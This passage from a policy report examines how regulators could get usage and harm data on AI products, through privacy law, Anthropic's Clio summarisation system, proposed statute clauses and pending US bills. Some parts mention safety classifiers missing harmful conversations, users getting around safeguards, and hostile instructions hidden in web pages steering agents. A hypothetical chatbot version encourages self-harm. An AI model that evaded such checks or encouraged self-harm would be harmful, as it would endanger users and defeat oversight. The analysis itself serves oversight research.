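Consent might resolve the problem. New York's rental law told platforms to obtain hosts' consent to disclosure, and allowed them to treat continued use of the site as consent. Airbnb called this coercion, but Engelmayer was not persuaded at that early stage because the platforms' own terms already warned hosts that the government might receive their data. Even if a court would accept it, consent given through terms of service does little to protect someone discussing an overdose. Congress, but not a state, could also write an exception into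 the Act for safety audits.

Users may have constitutional rights too. For decades, judges held that people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply this rule to records of where a person's phone had been. Chat logs can reveal at least as much as location history, so one can reasonably argue that *Carpenter* should protect them too.

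### Data minimisation in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to both the authority that demands personal data and the company that holds it. Each must limit the data to what is necessary for a specific purpose (data minimisation) and must not keep it in identifiable form for longer than necessary.

The EU's Court of Justice applied this principle in a 2022 case much like Airbnb's. Latvia's tax authority wanted a classified-advertising website to supply monthly data on people who advertised cars. The court held that the authority could demand such data if they were necessary for its specific purposes and it collected them for no longer than strictly necessary. A European AI regulator that wanted the 1,000 conversations would have to explain why 200 wouldn't be enough. It would also need a specific legal basis for handling health information, which the GDPR gives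 extra protection.

A duty to keep every conversation would be harder to defend. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court of Justice struck down an EU law that made telecoms companies store records of everyone's calls and messages for between six months and two years. The records showed who contacted whom and when, but not what they said. The order that made OpenAI preserve users' deleted chats for a copyright case covered the contents as well. A European law imposing the same duty on all developers would be open to a similar challenge.

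Truly anonymous statistics fall outside the GDPR. The European Data Protection Board's draft guidelines on anonymisation set three criteria, which Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) adopts for its own data releases. The data must not contain a combination of attributes unique to one person, be linkable to information held elsewhere about that person, or support a specific conclusion about an individual. Most of the monthly table would pass, but a row showing one teenager's death in March could fail if a local newspaper had reported it.

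### How a company can summarise conversations without showing them

Companies can answer many questions about conversations without letting anyone outside read them. The best-documented system is Anthropic's Clio, described by Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) in *Clio* and since renamed Anthropic Insights. It works in five steps:

1. *Extract attributes.* An AI model reads each conversation and answers set questions, such as what task the user wanted done, while leaving out private details. Ordinary software records simpler facts, such as the number of messages.
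2. *Cluster.* The system converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups answers whose numbers are close together. "How much ibuprofen can I take?" and "maximum daily paracetamol" would probably land in the same group.
3. *Apply minimum group sizes.* It discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. *Summarise.* A model reads examples of the extracted answers in each remaining group and writes a title and short description, again without private details.
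5. *Audit.* Another model checks the descriptions and removes any group whose description still contains private information.

Analysts see the descriptions and the size of each group. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations in several languages, the system put 94% in the right broad category. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49 in 2024. At that price, the health chatbot's 100 million monthly conversations would cost about $49,000 a month to process.

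This could give a regulator much of the exposure data that companies now leave out, such as how many conversations concern drug doses and how that number changes after an update. It can also reveal uses nobody thought to ask about. Tamkin and colleagues found a network of automated accounts generating search-engine spam, although no single conversation looked like a violation. They also compared Clio's groups with the output of Anthropic's existing safety classifiers and found groups the classifiers often missed. In one group of roleplay with sensitive themes, the classifiers had flagged only 31% of conversations. A regulator could ask for the same comparison to learn where a company's harm counts are probably too low.

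Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, each used the system to study about 250,000 conversations without seeing any of them. The teams chose their own questions and could publish unflattering findings.

### What summaries can't supply

Minimum group sizes can remove the rarest harms from the reported data. If the health chatbot gives 12 dangerous answers per million conversations, a sample of 250,000 would contain about three. The system would drop a group that small, and the regulator couldn't distinguish it from zero. The company could give the agency the exact count in confidence, but then the minimum group size would no longer protect those three users.

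Differential privacy is a more rigorous alternative for tables of numbers. It adds random noise so that one person's presence hardly affects the published figures. With a common setting, and if each person appears only once, the noise changes a count by at most 3 about 95% of the time. A published figure for 400 injuries would normally fall between 397 and 403, which is accurate enough for most purposes, but a figure for two deaths could fall anywhere from −1 to 5. Tamkin and colleagues explain that such formal guarantees are difficult to apply to Clio because it produces written descriptions.

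Evidence that Clio protects privacy is mixed. Anthropic gave specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the pilot's published results, and they couldn't. But *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) shows, using a local copy of the system, that private information can leak through its layered protections, and argues that only formal guarantees would be enough.

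Investigators also can't reconstruct a single incident from summaries, because they need the original conversation. When Anthropic uses Clio to investigate abuse, it switches off the minimum group sizes and the final audit, and lets a small number of authorised staff trace results back to accounts. Neither Clio nor the logs it summarises can show whether anyone took the dose. The pilot couldn't follow the same people for months because each study drew a new random sample.

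The results depend heavily on how the researcher words a question. In its guidance to the outside teams, Anthropic warns that a model asked to name a problem in every conversation will find one, however trivial. A regulator that asked "What did the chatbot do wrong?" could get a harm rate of 100%. The question needs to allow an answer such as "nothing notable". Anthropic withheld the results of one Oxford question because it suspected that bad wording had produced misleading descriptions.

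Nobody outside the company can easily check these results. In the pilot, Anthropic drew the samples, ran the model that judged them and reviewed the results before releasing them. It altered or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups in each study, including descriptions of how users had got around its safeguards, which a safety regulator might particularly want to see. The Imperial team tested whether the results exposed users but did not test their accuracy. Clio's 94% score measures how well the system sorts conversations by topic, so it doesn't show that the results are accurate either. An error rate of 6% is tolerable for estimating how many people ask about medicines, but it is thousands of times larger than a harm rate of 12 per million.

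To check a few hundred classifications against the original conversations, the agency would need users' consent or a clear legal exception, as it would for the 1,000-conversation sample.

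## What would a statute have to say to secure usable monitoring data?

An agency could publish reliable harm rates for AI products if one statute gave it powers that American and European law now divide among several bodies or do not grant at all. The statute would need about nine clauses, most of which address a failure in the existing rules for devices, vehicles or AI. The thresholds and deadlines suggested for each clause are judgments, and a legislature could reasonably choose others.

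### Who owes the duties, and from when

A registration duty would let the agency identify the companies the law covers before demanding anything else from them. Every company that offers an AI system to the American public, or hosts models for companies that do, would file a short yearly form listing its products, the models they use and its number of monthly users.

Congress would then have to choose whether the heavier duties depend on the computing power used to train a model or on the number of people who use it. A developer knows before release how much computing power it used, and the measure suits models that might help someone build a weapon, but it is a poor guide to everyday harm. A start-up with five million teenage users may not have trained a model at all, because it rents one from another company. A threshold of one million monthly users would cover that start-up, but a popular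 product could reach the threshold within weeks, so its maker would have to build a logging system before knowing whether the law required one.

User counts are a poor measure of activity for models that only a developer's own staff use, since a few hundred engineers may run thousands of AI agents. For these models, a statute could base the duties on computing power and require the developer to report hours of agent activity and tasks attempted. The duties should begin when the company first uses a model internally. For products already on sale, they should take effect within about 90 days, because an exemption like the EU's for existing high-risk systems could leave those products without logs for years.

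### A log that exists on the first day

Nobody can recover events that no one recorded, so the logging duty has to apply before release. The central sentence could read:

> A covered company shall make and keep records of the events listed in this section and any others the agency specifies by rule, and shall design each covered system to record those events automatically.

The word "make" removes any doubt that the duty to keep records includes a duty to create them, and "design" extends the duty to software that runs on a customer's machine. This would enact much of the Georgetown proposal by Cohen, Dvoskin and colleagues.

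For a chatbot, the statute could list these facts about each conversation:

- its time and length
- the product, the model version and the version of the developer's standing instructions
- any safety filter that intervened
- the user's age group, if the company knows it
- a code that links one account's conversations without naming the user

The company would also keep the full text of one in every 1,000 conversations, chosen at random. A service that handles 100 million conversations a month, with ten replies each, would add 200 gigabytes to its log every month if each reply took 200 bytes. Storing that costs very little, so most of the expense would come from redesigning and testing the software.

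An agent that edits files or books travel needs a more detailed log than a chatbot does. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan sort the causes of agent incidents into the system itself (such as its training), its context (such as a hostile instruction hidden in a web page) and cognitive errors (such as misunderstanding a request). To tell these causes apart after an agent deletes a customer's files, investigators would probably need a record of the request, what the agent read, its written reasoning, each tool it used and the permissions it had. Such a log contains far more private material than a chatbot's list of times and versions. A reasonable compromise is to keep agent logs for 90 days and the shorter list for three years, though investigators would then lose the details of any agent incident discovered more than 90 days after it happened.

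For open-weight models, the duty would have to fall on commercial hosts, and copies on private machines would remain outside it.

### Regular returns that include use

NHTSA could have asked for mileage and decided not to, so an AI statute should say that the agency "shall" collect exposure figures, rather than "may". Each quarter, companies would report the number of users, conversations, messages and hours of use for each version, along with the other data needed to calculate a harm rate. A company with no known harms would still file. Companies would also have to report each serious injury within five days of receiving any notice of it, whether or not the notice had been verified.

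Drafters would have to decide how much detail to demand. If 30 companies each filed four returns a year for each of three products, and each return took 40 hours, the total would be 14,400 hours a year, less than NHTSA expects its crash reports to take. Requiring the data to be broken down by twelve age groups and twenty types of use would multiply that figure.

Congress should also exempt these returns from the Paperwork Reduction Act, because a lapse in White House approval could otherwise let companies stop reporting. The exemption would remove a useful check on badly designed questions, so the agency should still have to publish its forms for comment.

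### Orders for new studies

A company may never have measured the harm its product does, so the agency needs the power to order a study. The triggers for an order should fit software better than the FDA's conditions about implants and life support do. They could include heavy use by minors, credible reports of death or serious injury, a marked rise in a reported rate, and a company's failure to estimate the share of harms it misses.

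Requiring a study automatically whenever injuries reach a fixed number would work badly. Suppose 40 products each average ten known injuries a quarter. If 15 injuries in a quarter triggered a study, chance alone would cause about 13 studies a year. Raising the trigger to 20 would cut that to about one every two years, but a product whose true rate had risen by half would then reach the trigger in only one quarter out of eight. It seems better to let the agency decide when to require a study and make it publish its reasons, though companies would be less certain about when they will have to pay for one.

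The statute should set a much shorter timetable than the FDA's. It could give a company 14 days to propose a monitoring plan and 30 more to start. The company would have to finish the monitoring even if it withdrew the product, and keep following the same people when a new version replaced the old one.

### Records, inspections and a freeze on deletion

A company's own reports can leave out the worst facts, as Cruise's did, so an AI agency would need authority to subpoena records, question staff under oath and inspect systems. It would also need the power to order companies to stop deleting data immediately and to provide the data in a form it can search.

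If a company objects, the independent review that the Fourth Amendment requires could delay a demand by weeks. The delay does little damage if the freeze on deletion stays in force during the dispute.

### Confidentiality and users' privacy

To limit the risks of storing private conversations, the statute should normally limit monitoring data to counts and let officials read conversations only to check those counts or investigate a serious incident. It could cap the size of each sample of conversations, require officials to read it on the company's premises, and forbid using it to prosecute users. Congress would also have to add an exception to the Stored Communications Act to allow this access.

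The statute should list in advance the figures the agency will publish, because this weakens later claims that publication was a taking of a trade secret. The list should include exposure, injuries by severity and the resulting rates. If the agency kept everything else closed, outside researchers could not check how a company had classified its conversations. The statute could give approved researchers access on the same terms as officials, though this would somewhat increase the risk of leaks.

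### Checking the company's figures

An auditor could estimate how much harm a company misses by planting artificial harmful conversations among the real ones and counting how many the company's classifier catches. If it caught 160 of 200, its sensitivity would be about 80%, plus or minus five or six percentage points. Planted cases may be easier to recognise than real ones, so the estimate may be too high.

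Deciding who does the checking is harder. Private auditors can expand quickly, but the companies they audit pay them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on one proposed framework, suggests that with only about five leading labs, government assessors could be faster and more independent. It also warns that an agency can enforce an approval rule only as far as its staffing allows. A threshold based on users would cover many more than five companies, which favours private auditors for routine checks and government staff for the largest developers, but the statute has to fund the agency either way.

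### Penalties

A daily fine as small as the FTC's would not deter a large developer. A daily fine of 0.01% of annual revenue would be $1 million for a company with $10 billion in revenue and $500 for one with $5 million. A small company might find $500 a day cheaper than building a log, so the agency would also need the power to seek a court order.

The statute should penalize missing, late or false reports, but never a high incident count in itself, because that would give companies a reason to look less hard for incidents. For the same reason, a report should not count as an admission that the product caused the injury. Injured users could still sue and use the underlying records, though they would lose a convenient piece of evidence.

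### Review and expiry

Agencies add questions more readily than they remove them, and a metric that was useful for one generation of models may be useless for the next. Any field the agency adds by rule could expire after three years unless the agency shows how it used the data. The exposure counts and the core log should not expire, because a gap would break the comparison between old and new versions. Renewing each field would take staff time the agency could otherwise spend analysing the data.

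### What the pending federal bills would require

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, with four co-sponsors from both parties, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The July text (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. It focuses on catastrophic risk, which it defines by the harm a single incident could cause, much as California's SB 53 does. A developer whose chatbot contributed to 60 separate suicides in a year would therefore probably not have to report them.

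For a catastrophic incident, a developer would report the date, why the incident qualifies as catastrophic, and whether it involved internal use. The regulator, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could add items by regulation. Those could include user numbers as a measure of exposure, but the regulator would get them only from companies that had an incident to report.

The July text also would not require developers to log how people use their models, though they would have to keep audit and assessment reports for at least five years. The regulator could require "ad hoc" assessments, for instance after an incident, but only of developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. These assessments are the closest the bill comes to a power to order studies. They would examine whether the company adequately controls catastrophic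 risk, and the bill would not require anyone to measure injuries among users.

The regulator would have no subpoena power. It could see the assessment reports on the largest developers and the materials behind them, so what it learned would depend heavily on what a private assessor had chosen to collect. The bill would let it raise the thresholds for coverage but never lower them, even if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that a single line in the definitions creates the office, which would have 180 days to write its main rules. The bill's fees would cover only the cost of registering developers.

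On November 19, Trahan published a summary of a revised version of the bill, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe the revision as the least prescriptive of three serious bills, with no binding federal safety standards. Their comparison doesn't mention broader requirements for what reports must contain, or a subpoena power. The one large change it identifies is that the revised bill leaves stronger state laws alone. The July text would have overridden new state laws on incident reporting by frontier developers, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best*.

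The bipartisan SAFE AI Act, sponsored by Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would include safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency powers, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Hashim and colleagues report that under the later discussion draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal or external use. These evaluators could easily count conversations if the law required it. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, by which time a developer might have replaced its model several times.

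Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, Targeted News Service reported. In September, Schiff (2026) had praised the idea of placing "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*. Despite its name, the bill seems to focus on the period before release, when a developer of an advanced model would need approval.

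In the table, "none described" means that Hashim and colleagues mention no such duty. Their comparison is short, so the full texts could still contain one.

| Bill | Usage counts | Built-in logging | Studies after release | Main emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER, July text | None, unless the regulator adds them to incident reports | None | Assessments of catastrophic risk at the largest developers | Catastrophic incidents, private verification |
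| FRONTIER, revised | None described | None described | None described | Private verification, power to block dangerous models |
| SAFE, discussion draft | None described | None described | None described | Government testing before use, safety standards, liability |
| MONITOR | None described | None described | None described | Approval before release |

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). It consists mainly of risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside labs, government power to block risky training, and a waiting period before developers use a much stronger model to help build the next one. These measures, too, mostly concern what a model might do, and would give a regulator little information about how often a released product hurts people.

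This emphasis makes sense for catastrophic risks such as engineered pandemics, because a regulator that waited for enough cases to estimate their rate would act too late. Everyday harms, however, happen often enough for a regulator to count them.

### How much should Congress leave to the agency?

Supporters of broad authority argue that any list of duties will soon become outdated. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, in a statement on Capitol Releases, said that "trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work". OpenAI's experience supports this, since no legislator would have thought to require a count of models using a web browser as a calculator.

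Freedman wants a market of private verifiers to supply the flexibility. In a letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and groups including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen want the government itself to set binding standards and require independent audits. The July FRONTIER text would have tested Freedman's approach, but with verifiers immune from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophic harm. Their main risk would have been losing their licences, whereas Freedman wants them to be "accountable for real-world outcomes".

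An agency with broad authority might choose not to use it, as NHTSA's decision on mileage shows, and judges might read vague wording narrowly.

Those who prefer short, explicit lists worry about burden, surveillance and capture, in which an industry comes to control its regulator. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology trade group, told the Washington Examiner, in *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, that the audits and data-sharing in an earlier draft could endanger trade secrets and private records. A reporting system that costs $500,000 a year would take 0.005% of revenue at a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, but 10% at one with $5 million, so large developers might welcome it as a barrier to competitors. An agency with an open-ended power to specify logs could also later order companies to record which users ask about protests.

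Keeping the list of duties short does not protect against regulatory capture if the companies write the list, because capture can produce weak rules as well as heavy ones. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that a draft bill Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers put the company's commercial interests first and was much weaker than FRONTIER.

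Others would rely on liability. A company that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to prevent them, and courts can order companies to produce evidence that no regulator has requested, as happened with OpenAI's chat logs in a copyright case. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that liability for severe harms would give a developer's other obligations real consequences, but that someone still has to turn the principle into a workable standard. The SAFE draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Because it concerns third parties, it fits an agent that hacks a stranger's website better than a chatbot that gives its own user bad advice.

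Liability suits, however, are a poor way to learn how often harm occurs. A plaintiff has to prove one injury and has little reason to count the conversations in which nothing went wrong. The threat of damages may also discourage a company from looking for harm, because its own findings could become evidence against it.

Voluntary sharing with immunity addresses that fear. In American aviation, pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to NASA can usually avoid a penalty. In July, Sen. Adam Schiff and three other legislators proposed a related bill to help AI companies share information about security threats (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026). But AI companies may still withhold information to protect their reputations, and immunity for actual injuries would leave victims to bear their own losses. Protecting only near-miss reports seems better, since nobody has a loss to recover.

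Much of the dispute over delegation becomes easier to resolve if Congress separates facts that will stay useful from measures that won't. Data on users, conversations and version dates will matter whatever AI systems look like in ten years, so the statute can require them explicitly. Definitions of harm will change, so the agency should set them, with expiry dates. The statute could also list things the agency may never require, such as a record of users' political views. Companies would still face some uncertainty about future metrics, and critics of surveillance would still have to trust officials to handle small samples of text.

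### From a first complaint to a published rate

Suppose a company runs a companion chatbot on its own servers, with ten million monthly users in the United States. On March 1, it replaces version 6 with version 7. Under the nine clauses, a case might go like this:

1. On April 20, a parent writes that a 16-year-old took an overdose after the chatbot called suicide a reasonable choice. The company reports this within five days without verifying it. Two emergency doctors send the agency similar accounts.
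2. On April 27, the agency freezes deletion of the relevant chats. The log shows that version 7 handled all three cases.
3. On May 4, the company supplies exposure figures. Users expressed suicidal intent in 190,000 conversations with version 6 in January and February, and in 200,000 with version 7 in March and April. Three injuries prove little at this point, because nobody knows how many went unreported under either version.
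4. By May 18, the company has taken 2,000 random conversations from the 200,000 and had version 6 answer the same messages. Reviewers find that version 7 encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it in 90 cases (4.5%), compared with 40 (2%) for version 6. An outside auditor rereads 200 of them and agrees.
5. On May 20, the company restores version 6. It still has to take part in any study.
6. In June, the agency orders a study, citing the injury reports and the number of teenage users. The company invites adults who had expressed suicidal intent to let researchers check their hospital records for the 60 days after the conversation. From each version's users, 20,000 agree.
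7. In September, the researchers report that hospitals treated 200 of the version 6 group for self-harm, and 250 of the version 7 group.

The rates are 100 and 125 per 10,000 people, a difference of 25. Allowing for chance, the true difference is probably between 4 and 46. If 150,000 people had the 200,000 conversations with version 7, it may have led to about 375 additional hospital visits, with a range of 60 to 690. The agency had learned of only three cases through complaints.

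In October, the agency publishes the share of bad replies and the hospital rate, with margins of error. It can be fairly confident that version 7 gave worse replies, because both versions answered the same messages. The evidence on injuries is weaker because self-harm varies with the seasons, so some of the difference between winter and spring might have occurred anyway. To account for this, the researchers would need to check the same months in an earlier year or among people who used other chatbots.

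The study would also miss anyone who died before giving consent. The agency could ask state health departments to match accounts against death records if Congress had written an exception for this into the privacy clause. Teenagers are harder to include because researchers would normally need a parent's permission, and teenagers who hide their conversations from their parents might be the ones most at risk.
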